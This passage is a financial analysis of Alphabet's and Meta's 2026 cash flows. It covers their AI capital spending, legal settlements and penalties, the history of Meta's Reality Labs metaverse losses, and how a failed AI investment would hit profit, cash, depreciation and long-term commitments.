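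Meta's operating cash flow may roughly equal its capital expenditure in 2026. It forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, and in the first nine months it turned about 53% of its revenue into operating cash flow. At that rate, the fourth quarter would produce about $40 billion, against at least $49 billion of capital expenditure. The full-year result would be between a $2 billion surplus and a $9 billion shortfall.

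Free cash flow also slightly overstates the cash Meta has left. The company pays its staff partly in shares, and when employees receive them, it keeps some of the shares and pays the employees' tax bill in cash. It counts these payments as financing, so they do not reduce free cash flow. They came to $8.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and dividends took another $2.7 billion. Together they used up most of Meta's $13.2 billion of free cash flow for the period. Meta bought back no shares in those six months, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025.

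Alphabet's third quarter was worse than usual, but it fitted a trend. Free cash flow fell at both Alphabet and Meta in each quarter of 2026, and both planned to spend more in the next quarter.

### Running short by choice

A company can run out of free cash flow because it earns too little or because it decides to invest more, and the remedies are different. In a normal year Harbour has $40 million of operating cash flow and spends $25 million on capital expenditure. It would be $5 million short if advertisers left and operating cash flow fell to $20 million, or if advertising held up and it raised capital expenditure to $45 million. After the rise in spending, Harbour could return to its old budget and have $15 million left over. After the fall in advertising, it would have to cut capital expenditure to $20 million just to break even, and might have to stop replacing worn-out servers.

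A rough test of which case applies is what free cash flow would have been if capital expenditure had stayed at its 2023 level. According to their annual accounts, Alphabet spent $32.3 billion that year and Meta $28.1 billion, including finance leases. The table spreads those amounts evenly over the year.

| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Actual free cash flow | Free cash flow at 2023 capex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
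| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | 42.3 | −9.1 | 34.2 |
| Alphabet, first nine months | 127.1 | −4.8 | 103.0 |
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | −2.1 | 25.8 |
| Meta, first nine months | 96.9 | 11.0 | 75.8 |

By this estimate, both companies fell short because they chose to invest more than they did in 2023. If they had kept investment at its 2023 level, Alphabet would have had more than $100 billion left over in nine months, and Meta about $76 billion.

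These figures are too high in one respect, because heavy investment has reduced the companies' tax bills. Meta paid $2.0 billion of income tax in the first half of 2026, down from $5.5 billion a year earlier, although its profit before tax was slightly higher. If the companies could deduct every extra dollar of capital expenditure immediately at the federal rate of 21%, spending at the 2023 level would have raised their tax bills over the nine months by about $23 billion for Alphabet and $14 billion for Meta. The real increase would be smaller, since most buildings and foreign data centres don't qualify for immediate deduction. Even with the full increase, Alphabet would have had about $80 billion left and Meta about $62 billion.

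The income that the new data centres have already earned is harder to allow for. Google Cloud could not have doubled its revenue in a year with only the servers it had in 2023, and Meta credits AI with some of its advertising growth. Operating cash flow would have been lower without the investment, but nobody has published by how much.

Capital spending at the 2023 level would no longer cover Alphabet's depreciation. That level works out at $8.1 billion a quarter, while depreciation reached $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company that invests less than its depreciation is broadly letting its equipment run down, although after a retreat from AI it might not want to replace everything.

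On the other hand, the table understates the cash Meta would have had if it had kept to its 2023 plans, because AI has raised the companies' running costs as well as their capital expenditure. Meta's research and development expense rose from $25.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $39.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Part of the increase was pay in shares rather than cash, and not all of it was for AI, but Meta would have avoided some of this expense under its 2023 plans.

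The technology analyst Luke Lango came to a similar conclusion about Alphabet after its results. Gerut quotes him as calling the shortage a "how do we pay for it" problem, not a lack of demand. Lango also thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for AI with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. David Wagner of the investment firm Aptus Capital Advisors put more weight on advertising. Search revenue had grown 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 17% in the second, but only 12% in the third, when analysts had expected 15%. Wagner worried that AI was taking business from Search.

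Both could be right, in which case the shortage is less of a free choice than it looks in the table. Alphabet decided on its spending when Search was growing faster, and it has since signed contracts that limit how quickly it can cut back. If growth continues to slow, part of the shortage could come from weak income rather than the decision to invest, even if Alphabet doesn't change its plans.

### Legal claims on the same cash

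Fines and settlements also use cash from advertising, and they reduce profit and cash at different times. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle a case brought by a group of US state attorneys general over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health. It deducted $9.9 billion from its third-quarter operating profit, leaving $13.0 billion instead of $22.9 billion.

Meta had probably not paid most of the money by the end of September. It made a net profit of $9.9 billion in the quarter, but its operations produced $32.8 billion of cash. Depreciation and pay in shares, which came to $14.0 billion in the second quarter, would account for a little over half of the difference, and a charge recorded but not yet paid would account for nearly all the rest. If Meta had paid the whole $9.9 billion at once, free cash flow would have been about −$12 billion.

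According to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, although the amount depends on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. Spread evenly, that is $1.8 billion a year, or between 1% and 2% of Meta's operating cash flow at its 2026 rate. Advertising can cover payments of this size for the full decade.

A penalty in New Mexico is a more serious threat because Meta might have to pay it all at once. On 21 October 2026, hours before Meta published its results, a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In that scandal, a political consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. A jury had found more than 43 million violations, so the penalty is about $580 per violation. The law would have allowed a penalty of almost $220 billion. Meta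 plans to appeal and may pay much less or nothing.

The $25 billion is more than twice Meta's free cash flow in the first nine months of 2026, and more than a quarter of the cash and securities it held in June. The company's forecasts do not seem to include it. Meta raised its forecast of total expenses for the year from $165 billion to $169 billion in July to $175 billion to $179 billion in October, and the $10 billion increase is almost exactly the charge for the settlement with the states.

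Meta recorded $2.4 billion of legal charges in the second quarter, and in July it warned that further trials over young users "may ultimately result in a material loss".

Alphabet's largest recent payment settled a fine that the European Commission imposed on Google in 2018 over the terms on which it licensed Android, its operating system for phones. Rijo found the $5.2 billion payment in Alphabet's quarterly filing. Alphabet had already deducted the fine from its 2018 profit, so the payment reduced Alphabet's cash but not its profit, the reverse of Meta's settlement. If Alphabet paid in the third quarter, the payment accounts for about 25% of the swing in working capital, and without it the cash shortfall would have been $3.9 billion instead of $9.1 billion. Alphabet also recorded a $1.0 billion charge for two fines under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online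 platforms, and appealed against both in October.

None of these sums would have strained either company in 2025. Alphabet spent $45.4 billion on share buybacks that year, enough to pay the Android fine eight times over, and Meta could have covered most of a $25 billion penalty by cancelling six months of buybacks. With buybacks stopped and free cash flow negative, a large fine has to come out of savings, new borrowing or the AI budget.

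## What Meta's metaverse spending showed

Advertising has already paid for one very large bet at Meta. Between January 2019 and September 2026, Reality Labs lost $100.9 billion, while Family of Apps made nearly five times as much. Meta reported an operating profit every year. But advertising revenue fell only in 2022, so this record comes mostly from years when advertising was growing.

### What Meta set out to build

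Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In a letter published the same day, Zuckerberg described the metaverse as a successor to the mobile internet. People would meet, play and work inside shared three-dimensional spaces instead of looking at a screen, using headsets at first and later ordinary-looking glasses. He hoped that within a decade the metaverse would reach a billion people and host hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce.

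Meta also had a defensive reason for the project. Its apps run mostly on phones whose software Apple and Google control, so either company can change the rules under which Meta sells ads. A successful headset would give Meta a platform of its own.

Meta had been working on virtual reality since 2014, when it bought the headset maker Oculus for about $2 billion. The cheapest Quest 2 headset went on sale in 2020 at $299, and the Quest Pro followed in October 2022 at about $1,500. Horizon Worlds, a virtual world in which users appear as cartoon figures, opened to adults in the US and Canada in December 2021. Ten months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, against an original target of 500,000 by the end of 2022. Meta also developed camera glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban, and began selling them in September 2021.

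In October 2021 Meta warned investors that Reality Labs would reduce that year's operating profit by about $10 billion and that the spending would continue for years. The $10 billion estimate proved accurate.

### The losses year by year

The figures up to 2021 come from Meta's first segment results, published in February 2022. Those for 2022 and 2023 come from Meta (2024), and later ones come from the company's subsequent results and 杨.

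| $ billion | Reality Labs revenue | Reality Labs operating loss | Family of Apps operating profit | Loss as a share of that profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 16% |
| 2020 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 39.3 | 17% |
| 2021 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 56.9 | 18% |
| 2022 | 2.2 | 13.7 | 42.7 | 32% |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 16.1 | 62.9 | 26% |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 17.7 | 87.1 | 20% |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 19.2 | 102.5 | 19% |
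| January to September 2026 | 1.3 | 12.8 | 67.4 | 19% |
| **Total** | **13.6** | **100.9** | **487.3** | **21%** |

In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Reality Labs lost $4.1 billion on revenue of $0.4 billion.

TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put the division's total losses at nearly $88 billion by mid-2026, while the table gives $96.7 billion. The difference matches the losses from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020, which TechSpot's figure seems to leave out.

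Revenue roughly doubled in both 2020 and 2021, as UploadVR noted when Meta first published the figures. But revenue in 2025 was slightly lower than in 2021, while the loss had nearly doubled. The early growth could reasonably have led an investor at the time to see the losses as the early costs of a fast-growing business.

The label "metaverse losses" is also slightly imprecise, because Reality Labs includes the glasses. In late 2022, Meta said about half of the segment's spending went to augmented reality, which adds digital images to a view of the real world. A much smaller share went to Horizon Worlds.

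Meta's metaverse losses equaled a third of Family of Apps profit in 2022, twice the share of three years earlier. Much of the increase came from a fall in advertising profit. If Family of Apps had earned as much as it did in 2021, the same losses would have equaled 24% of its profit.

### Apple's tracking change and the slump of 2022

In April 2021 Apple updated the iPhone's software to make apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and many people refused. Suppose someone taps a shoe shop's ad on Instagram and buys the shoes two days later in the shop's own app. Before the update, Meta could use an identifier on the phone to help match the sale to the ad. If the buyer refuses permission, Meta can no longer use that identifier. The shop then knows less about how many sales its ad produced, and Meta's software has less data on who buys shoes. The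 shop may bid less for each click, even if the ad sells as many shoes as before.

On Meta's February 2022 earnings call, chief financial officer David Wehner estimated that Apple's policy would cost the company on the order of $10 billion that year. That was more than 8% of its 2021 revenue. The estimate depends on how much Meta would have earned without the policy, which nobody can observe. Meta had also campaigned publicly against the policy, which gave it a reason to emphasise the damage.

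Even if the $10 billion figure is accurate, it explains only part of the slowdown. Revenue grew 37% in 2021 and shrank 1% in 2022, to $116.6 billion. With another $10 billion, it would have grown 7% in 2022. A strong dollar reduced revenue by roughly another $6 billion, and TikTok was competing for the same users. Meta had responded to TikTok with Reels, but it showed fewer ads there than in its older feeds, and it estimated that the shift cost it more than $500 million a quarter. Advertisers were also cutting budgets at both Google and Meta.

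Meta (2023) reported that it showed 18% more ads in 2022 than in 2021, but the average price of an ad fell 16%. In the second quarter of 2022, total revenue fell from a year earlier for the first time since the company went public. In each of the next two quarters, it was down 4% from a year earlier.

A 1% fall in annual revenue would not have caused a crisis at Meta on its own. Family of Apps took in $1.2 billion less than in 2021, but its operating profit fell by $14.3 billion because its costs rose by $13.1 billion. About $4 billion of that rise came from restructuring, mostly from giving up offices and data centre projects and laying off staff. The rest came largely from hiring and building for growth that did not arrive. Meta announced layoffs in November, but its reported headcount at the end of 2022 was still 20% higher than a year before. That figure still included most of the people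 who were leaving, according to Shacknews' *Facebook Reality Labs lost $13.7 billion in 2022*.

Meta's capital expenditure also rose, from $19.2 billion in 2021 to $32.0 billion in 2022. Its free cash flow fell to $173 million in the third quarter of 2022, from about $9.5 billion a year earlier. Little of the capital expenditure went to the metaverse. In February 2023 Meta told investors that "substantially all" of it continued to support Family of Apps, and the previous October it had attributed nearly all the growth in capital expenditure planned for 2023 to AI capacity. So AI was already straining Meta's cash in 2022, although much of the public argument was about headsets.

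### Altimeter's letter and the year of efficiency

Meta's shares fell sharply twice that year, both times after quarterly results. In February, they dropped 22.6% in after-hours trading, losing nearly $200 billion of market value (Fortune, 2022), and closed the next day down 26%. Meta had published the Reality Labs losses in full for the first time, but it had also forecast weak revenue growth, described the cost of Apple's policy and reported a small fall in daily Facebook users.

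The second drop came in October. On the 24th Brad Gerstner, who runs Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that owned Meta shares, published an open letter to Zuckerberg and the board. He argued that Meta had lost investors' confidence by hiring too many people and spending too freely. He called an investment of more than $100 billion in an unknown future "super-sized and terrifying". He made three demands and expected that meeting them would double Meta's free cash flow to about $40 billion a year.

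Two days later Meta forecast that its total expenses would rise to between $96 billion and $101 billion in 2023, and that Reality Labs' losses would grow significantly. The shares fell 25% in a day. On 3 November they closed at $88.91, 77% below their peak of September 2021.

On 9 November Meta announced that it would lay off about 11,000 people, 13% of its staff. Zuckerberg wrote that he had wrongly expected the pandemic surge in online commerce to last. He then called 2023 the "Year of Efficiency". In March Meta announced another 10,000 job cuts and closed 5,000 vacancies. The table compares Altimeter's demands with what Meta did.

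| Altimeter's demand | Outcome in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on staff by at least 20% | Headcount fell 22%, from 86,482 to 67,317 |
| Cut capital expenditure from about $30 billion to $25 billion a year | It fell from $32.0 billion to $28.1 billion |
| Spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse | Reality Labs' loss rose from $13.7 billion to $16.1 billion |

Meta more or less met the first demand, partly met the second and ignored the third. Its new chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors in February 2023 that Reality Labs' losses would increase again, Forkast reported. On the same call, Zuckerberg said, "Our priorities haven't changed since last year," according to Fortune (2023). Shareholders could press him but could not overrule him, because he controls a majority of the votes.

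It is hard to say how much the letter mattered, because Meta's share price collapsed within days and the company may already have been planning layoffs. But Meta did make cuts, and its total expenses in 2023 were $88.2 billion, nearly $8 billion below the bottom of the range it had forecast in October 2022. Free cash flow reached $43.0 billion, slightly above Gerstner's target, although Meta spent more than three times as much on Reality Labs as he wanted.

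### How much of the share price fall came from the metaverse

Meta's shares fell 64% during 2022, from $336.35 to $120.34. Part of the fall came from lower profit, as earnings per share dropped from $13.77 to $8.59. The rest came from investors paying less for each dollar of earnings, about $14 instead of $24.

If investors had still paid 24 times earnings, Meta's shares would have fallen by $126.50. Reality Labs' loss widened by $3.5 billion in 2022, which was 20% of the fall in Meta's operating profit, so 20% of the $126.50 can be attributed to Reality Labs. The fall beyond that $126.50 came from the lower multiple.

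| Cause of the fall in 2022 | $ per share | Share of the fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lower profit at Family of Apps | 101.5 | 47% |
| Wider losses at Reality Labs | 25.0 | 12% |
| Lower price for each dollar of profit | 89.5 | 41% |
| **Total** | **216.0** | **100%** |

The split depends on the order of the steps. If the multiple falls first, Reality Labs accounts for only about 7%.

The last row of the table could hide a larger effect, because investors may have paid less for each dollar of profit out of fear that Zuckerberg would waste it. But interest rates were rising, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, also fell by a third. If Meta's multiple had fallen by only a third, the shares would have ended the year at about $140, $20 higher than they did. If the metaverse caused that whole $20 loss, as well as the $25 in the table, it caused about a fifth of the fall.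 This is a rough upper estimate, and it would be higher if lower profits, rather than lower multiples, caused much of the index's fall.

The timing supports a modest figure. Reality Labs could account for the whole fall in Meta's operating profit in the fourth quarter of 2021, because its loss widened by $1.2 billion from a year earlier while Family of Apps earned more. Fortune said at the time that the spending explained much of the fall in net profit. A year later, quarterly operating profit fell by $6.2 billion, according to figures in Zacks, and Reality Labs accounted for only $1.0 billion of that.

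Investors' behaviour in 2023 also suggests that metaverse losses were not the main reason for the earlier fall in Meta's shares. On 1 February Meta announced that Reality Labs had lost $4.3 billion in a quarter, its largest loss until then, and lowered its forecast of total expenses. The shares rose almost 20%, according to The Block's *Meta’s Zuckerberg calls AR 'a research problem' as metaverse losses jump* (2023). They nearly tripled over the year while the metaverse losses kept growing.

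The metaverse spending had a longer-lasting effect on investors' trust. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, an analysis of the October 2025 results, described Reality Labs as a "scarring" misallocation of capital that had made investors doubt Meta's judgement about AI as well. Higher spending forecasts had just pushed the shares down. A failed bet can therefore make the next one harder to finance, even if the company could easily afford the first.

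### Did advertising absorb the loss?

Meta passed the profit test comfortably, with an operating profit of $28.9 billion in 2022 after paying for Reality Labs. If each lost advertising dollar had cut profit by 80 cents, as at Harbour, advertising revenue would have had to fall by another $36 billion, or almost a third, before the company made an operating loss.

Meta also passed the cash test, but by a smaller margin. Its free cash flow fell from $38.4 billion in 2021 to $18.4 billion in 2022. Meta still spent $27.9 billion buying back its own shares, and it would not have needed to draw on savings or borrow without those buybacks.

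Meta sold its first bonds in August 2022, raising about $10 billion, but it held $40.7 billion of cash and securities at the end of the year, so debt was never a danger.

Advertising paid for the metaverse in 2022. Investors forced no change at Reality Labs, but they helped force layoffs and a smaller building programme in the rest of the company. Part of the burden fell on the employees who lost their jobs, most of whom worked outside Reality Labs.

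The slump was short, and Meta may have been lucky that advertising recovered before shareholders lost patience. That is a good reason to doubt that its advertising business can reliably absorb losses from failed bets. Revenue was growing again by the first quarter of 2023, when Meta (2023) reported a rise of 3%, and it grew 16% over the whole year. Family of Apps made $20.2 billion more profit than in 2022, with $18.6 billion of the increase coming from higher revenue and only $1.7 billion from lower costs.

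Meta was only partly responsible for that recovery, which had two sources unrelated to the metaverse. Advertisers based in China, including online retailers selling to customers abroad, supplied about a third of the increase in revenue. Meta also credited AI, which was choosing more of the posts and ads that people saw.

The objection is partly right, but it understates the cost cuts. Costs at Family of Apps had risen by $13.1 billion in 2022, so holding them slightly below their 2022 level saved much more than $1.7 billion compared with letting them keep rising.

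The recovery also mattered more for Meta's AI plans than for the metaverse. If Family of Apps had kept making $42.7 billion a year, as it did in 2022, Reality Labs' actual 2025 loss would have taken 45% of that profit and left Meta with $23.5 billion. Advertising could therefore have covered the metaverse's losses through a long stagnation. But operations produced only $50.5 billion of cash in 2022, and Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was $72.2 billion. Without the recovery, Meta would have had to borrow heavily or scale back its AI plans well before 2026.

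Meta's metaverse spending is least useful as evidence about a severe advertising slump, because the company's revenue fell only 1% in the worst year. It also did not test whether a failed bet can damage the advertising business, because poor headset sales do not make people stop using Instagram.

### Cuts to the division and the case for smart glasses

Meta did not rein in spending on Reality Labs until its 2026 budget. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that executives were considering cuts of up to 30% to the metaverse budget, and Meta's shares rose more than 3% that day. In January 2026 Meta cut about 1,500 jobs at Reality Labs, roughly a tenth of the division's staff, and closed several game studios. In May it cut about 8,000 more jobs across the company, at a cost of $1.2 billion in severance pay, according to Meta.

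These cuts have reduced the losses only slightly so far. In January Meta expected Reality Labs to lose about as much in 2026 as in 2025, when it lost $19.2 billion. By October it expected a loss of $18 billion to $19 billion, according to Output Lag's report on the earnings call, *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). The division had lost $12.8 billion by the end of September, so the forecast implies a loss of $5.2 billion to $6.2 billion in the fourth quarter, which includes the holiday season.

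Meta expects a larger improvement in 2027. GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3* quotes Zuckerberg telling investors that the operating loss would fall to "around $15B next year" and then trend towards profitability. Meta would release new virtual reality devices only after major breakthroughs, and would slow its investment in this area to focus on "personal superintelligence", its name for very capable AI that serves individual users. Its next device, a pair of virtual reality glasses priced at about $1,300, is due in spring 2027. Meta has not announced a new Quest.

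Gerut reported that Meta would move money from Reality Labs into AI, but the sums are small compared with its AI budget. Cutting Reality Labs' loss from $18 billion or $19 billion to $15 billion would free $3 billion to $4 billion a year, enough for about nine days of capital expenditure at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

Meta's defenders can reply that the bet has not wholly failed, because it produced a product people want. EssilorLuxottica reported selling more than 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total. The glasses take photographs, play sound and let the wearer talk to Meta's AI assistant. They are very different from the shared virtual worlds envisioned in 2021, but Zuckerberg had always expected glasses to replace headsets eventually, and much of Reality Labs' research went into them.

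The glasses have made little difference to Meta's accounts. Reality Labs' revenue rose only 3% in 2025. In October, Android Central's *Reality Labs, taxes hit Meta hard in Q3 2025 earnings* reported that the division would probably do worse the next quarter without a new Quest headset, and revenue that quarter was 12% lower than a year earlier. Revenue fell 6% in the third quarter of 2026 because higher sales of glasses only partly offset lower sales of Quest headsets, according to Output Lag. The glasses' small effect is probably partly because EssilorLuxottica makes them and sells many of them itself. At $299, a low price for the range, 7 million pairs would bring in $2.1 billion, almost as much as Reality Labs' entire 2025 revenue, including headsets. Much of what customers pay must therefore go to EssilorLuxottica and other shops.

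If Meta earned $100 on each pair before research costs, it would have to sell 150 million more pairs a year to cover a loss of $15 billion. That is over twenty times what EssilorLuxottica sold in 2025. Glasses could still become a good business on a smaller scale if Meta cut the research or also earned money from services. Zuckerberg has said he expects services and AI to bring in part of the profit. In that case, the most successful product of the metaverse bet would depend on the AI bet, and a failure of AI could add to the losses at Reality Labs.

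## How a loss on AI would differ from the loss on the metaverse

Reality Labs lost $100.9 billion over almost eight years, and Meta could have cut the spending in any of those years. A loss of the same size on AI would use up cash sooner, reduce profit later and be harder to stop, because much of the money goes into servers, buildings and long contracts. It might also leave the company with more useful assets, since servers bought to run AI models can do other work, while research on an unpopular headset is hard to sell.

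### Three ways to fail

An investment in a frontier model can fail because rivals build better models and win the customers, or because too few people and businesses will pay for any company's models. It can also fail if many customers pay but competition pushes the price down to cost, so that sales never repay the investment.

| What goes wrong | What keeps most of its value | What loses most of its value |
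|---|---|---|
| Rivals have better models | Servers, data centres and power contracts, which the rivals may want | The model and the research behind it |
| Too few customers pay | Servers that advertising and other existing products can use; land and grid connections | Surplus servers, unsold chips and leases on empty buildings |
| Competition pushes the price down to cost | Servers that are cheap to run; products that use AI without selling it | The profit from selling access to models; older servers that use a lot of power |

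Meta is probably more exposed than Alphabet to rivals with better models, because it launched Muse Wonder only in the third quarter of 2026. Zuckerberg called it Meta's ["first frontier model"] in the company's results. But a weak model would reduce the value of Meta's servers less than other kinds of AI failure would.

Price competition can make owners lose most of what they paid for their servers, even if every server is in use. Suppose a server costs $50,000, lasts five years and needs $3,000 a year for electricity and upkeep. Its owner has to earn $13,000 a year to break even. Once the owner has bought it, though, renting it out for $6,000 a year is better than leaving it idle, because the $50,000 has already been spent. If many companies have spare servers, the rent can fall almost to $3,000 a year.

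### Expensed and capitalised losses

Most of Meta's spending on Reality Labs reduced its profit at about the time the cash went out. In the first quarter of 2026, employee pay made up $2.5 billion, or 57%, of the division's $4.4 billion in costs, according to Meta's *Segment Information (Tables)* (2026). At Family of Apps, which has far more servers to depreciate, the share was 42%.

The table compares two projects that cost $100 billion each. One company spends $20 billion a year on research for five years and expenses it. The other buys $100 billion of servers at the start, depreciates them over five years, and finds at the end of the third year that they are worthless. The figures leave out tax and running costs.

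| Effect in $ billion | Research: profit | Research: cash | Servers: profit | Servers: cash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Year 1 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −100 |
| Year 2 | −20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Year 3 | −20 | −20 | −60 | 0 |
| Year 4 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 5 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−100** | **−100** | **−100** | **−100** |

In the third year the company with the servers deducts the usual $20 billion of depreciation and writes off the remaining $40 billion.

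If each company also has an advertising business that brings in $30 billion a year, the company doing research has $10 billion left every year and never needs outside money. The company buying servers reports a profit of $10 billion in the first year but is $70 billion short of cash. In the third year it is comfortably taking in cash, but it reports its only loss, of $30 billion, because it writes off money it spent three years earlier.

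The research company can also give up early. If it does so at the end of the third year, it has lost $60 billion and keeps the other $40 billion. The owner of the servers can limit its loss to $60 billion only by selling them for their full book value of $40 billion.

The delay can be longer in practice, because depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use. Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of September 2026, up from $78.6 billion nine months earlier (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). None of that money had yet reduced profit through depreciation. In the third quarter, Alphabet's depreciation was less than a sixth of its capital expenditure.

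A failed AI project might never lead to a large write-off. Under US accounting rules, a company tests assets that produce cash together as a group, and writes them down only if the cash it expects from the group is less than their recorded value. Servers from a failed AI project may belong to a group that also runs Search or Instagram, and the cash expected from those businesses could easily exceed the group's recorded value. The company would then keep depreciating the servers, perhaps over a shorter period, and the loss would appear as several years of lower profit margins.

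### How long AI chips stay useful

Companies disagree about how long that period should be. In 2023 Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six, which cut that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. In January 2025 Meta moved to five and a half years for most of its servers and expected this to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. At the same time, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster.

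Alphabet's recent accounts are still consistent with depreciating servers and network equipment over about six years. In June 2026 the company had $247.2 billion of technical infrastructure in service, about 60% of it servers and network equipment (Alphabet, 2026). Spread over six years, the depreciation on that $148 billion of equipment would be about $25 billion a year. The company's total depreciation ran at $33 billion a year in the third quarter, and buildings could account for the difference. Over three years, depreciation on the same equipment would be $49 billion a year, more than that total. This is a rough check, since some of the servers may be fully depreciated and still running.

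Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that companies should not depreciate chips over such long periods when the product cycle is two to three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (Feeley, 2026) raises a similar concern about lenders, who are accepting AI chips as collateral "with a short clock".

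The best argument that chips have a short useful life is that a new chip usually does more work for the same power, so a company that can't get a bigger grid connection may replace old chips that still work. But companies can also move old chips to easier jobs. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use.

Vahdat's evidence comes from a chip shortage, when almost any working chip is worth running. It does not show what an eight-year-old chip would earn if newer ones were idle. A six-year life is therefore less plausible if AI fails than if it succeeds, so an investor estimating the loss from a failure can't treat the accounting life as fixed.

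Halving the life of Alphabet's servers would add about $25 billion a year to depreciation, equal to 15% of operating profit at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Alphabet would still pass the profit test by a wide margin. The effect on cash would be more serious, because the company would have to buy replacements twice as often for any servers it still needed.

### What the companies have promised to pay

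Meta could shrink Reality Labs by laying off staff and paying severance. If it ended an AI project, it could spend years paying for equipment, rent and electricity it no longer wanted.

The table shows how much Alphabet and Meta had committed to spend. Alphabet reported its own June figures, and its September figures come from Rijo. Meta's June figures come from the news site BTW Media, and its September figures come from 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same figure for Meta's September commitments.

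| $ billion | End of June 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alphabet: purchase commitments | 811.0 | 924.4 |
| Alphabet: leases not yet started | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Alphabet: backstops and guarantees for others | 75.5 | 98.5 |
| Meta: non-cancelable commitments | 349.3 | 454.5 |
| Meta: leases not yet started | 279 | 355.7 |

In those three months Meta's non-cancelable commitments grew by $105 billion, slightly more than Reality Labs had lost since the start of 2019. Commitments are not losses, because Meta gets something for the money, but the increase shows how much faster the company can now take on spending it can't cancel.

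Alphabet had $811.0 billion of commitments in June, of which $200.7 billion was short-term, generally meaning due within a year. That is more than the roughly $180 billion its operations produced in the twelve months to September. Most of the commitments were for servers, chips and parts, and Alphabet expected its long-term supply agreements to run generally through 2030. Its energy contracts last between two and 26 years, some of them until 2054. They generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of energy even if it uses less, and Alphabet says leaving early brings "substantive termination fees". The leases start between 2026 and 2031, run for up to 26 years and cannot be cancelled.

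Alphabet described $707.0 billion of the June total as fixed or guaranteed payments under contracts with more than a year to run. The other $104 billion is probably mostly shorter contracts and open purchase orders. Some of these may be easier to cancel, but Alphabet doesn't say how many.

Some of Alphabet's commitments are for things other than the AI bet, including video rights for YouTube, servers for Search, and parts for chips that it will sell to other companies. Alphabet's customers had also committed to $567.7 billion of future purchases by September, probably nearly all from Google Cloud, which accounted for 99% of the total in June. The $567.7 billion excludes contracts that customers can cancel.

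But customers can keep their promises only if they are able to pay, and Alphabet is helping to support some of them. Rijo found that the total includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a computing venture between Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone. Alphabet owns a minority stake in Crux and has earmarked $10.0 billion of future guarantees for it, according to Sean.

The $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees costs Alphabet little unless another company fails. For example, a young AI company may want to rent a data centre that a developer has yet to build. Lenders doubt that the company will survive, so Alphabet promises to pay the rent if the company fails. By the end of September, Alphabet had signed $48.0 billion of these backstops, which last up to 15 years and shrink as tenants pay their rent. It planned another $27.7 billion. The remaining $22.8 billion mainly guarantees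 orders of power equipment.

If one tenant fails, Alphabet can sublet the building or move in, which might be welcome when Google Cloud is short of space. If many fail because AI has disappointed, Alphabet would owe rent on buildings that neither it nor anyone else wanted, though in some cases it can end the lease by making a termination payment. Alphabet has also agreed to invest up to $20.0 billion in a private company by 2030, but only if the company meets certain targets, so an early failure would reduce the amount Alphabet has to invest.

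### Meta's contracts and Hyperion

Meta's commitments include computing power rented from cloud companies, electricity, and the manufacture of headsets and glasses. At the end of March, $47.7 billion of these payments was due in 2027, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts. By the end of September, that amount had risen to $121.4 billion, 金融界 reported. At its 2026 pace, Meta's operating cash flow is about $137 billion a year. The two figures overlap because operating cash flow is what remains after Meta pays its running costs, including cloud rent.

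Some of Meta's contracts are more flexible. Its renewable energy agreements have no fixed or minimum volume, so it pays only for what it buys. It may also have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but will owe less if the provider can sell the capacity to someone else. That protects Meta if only its own models fail, but if the whole industry has too many servers, the provider will find no other buyer and Meta will owe the full amount.

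CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI servers, has filed contracts under which customers must pay only if it delivers, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *CoreWeave*. CoreWeave has removed some customers' names from its filings, but press reports have linked an $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 to its contracts with Meta. If Meta's terms are similar, it could also refuse to pay for servers that never arrive, but it would still have to pay for servers that arrive on time, even if it no longer wanted them.

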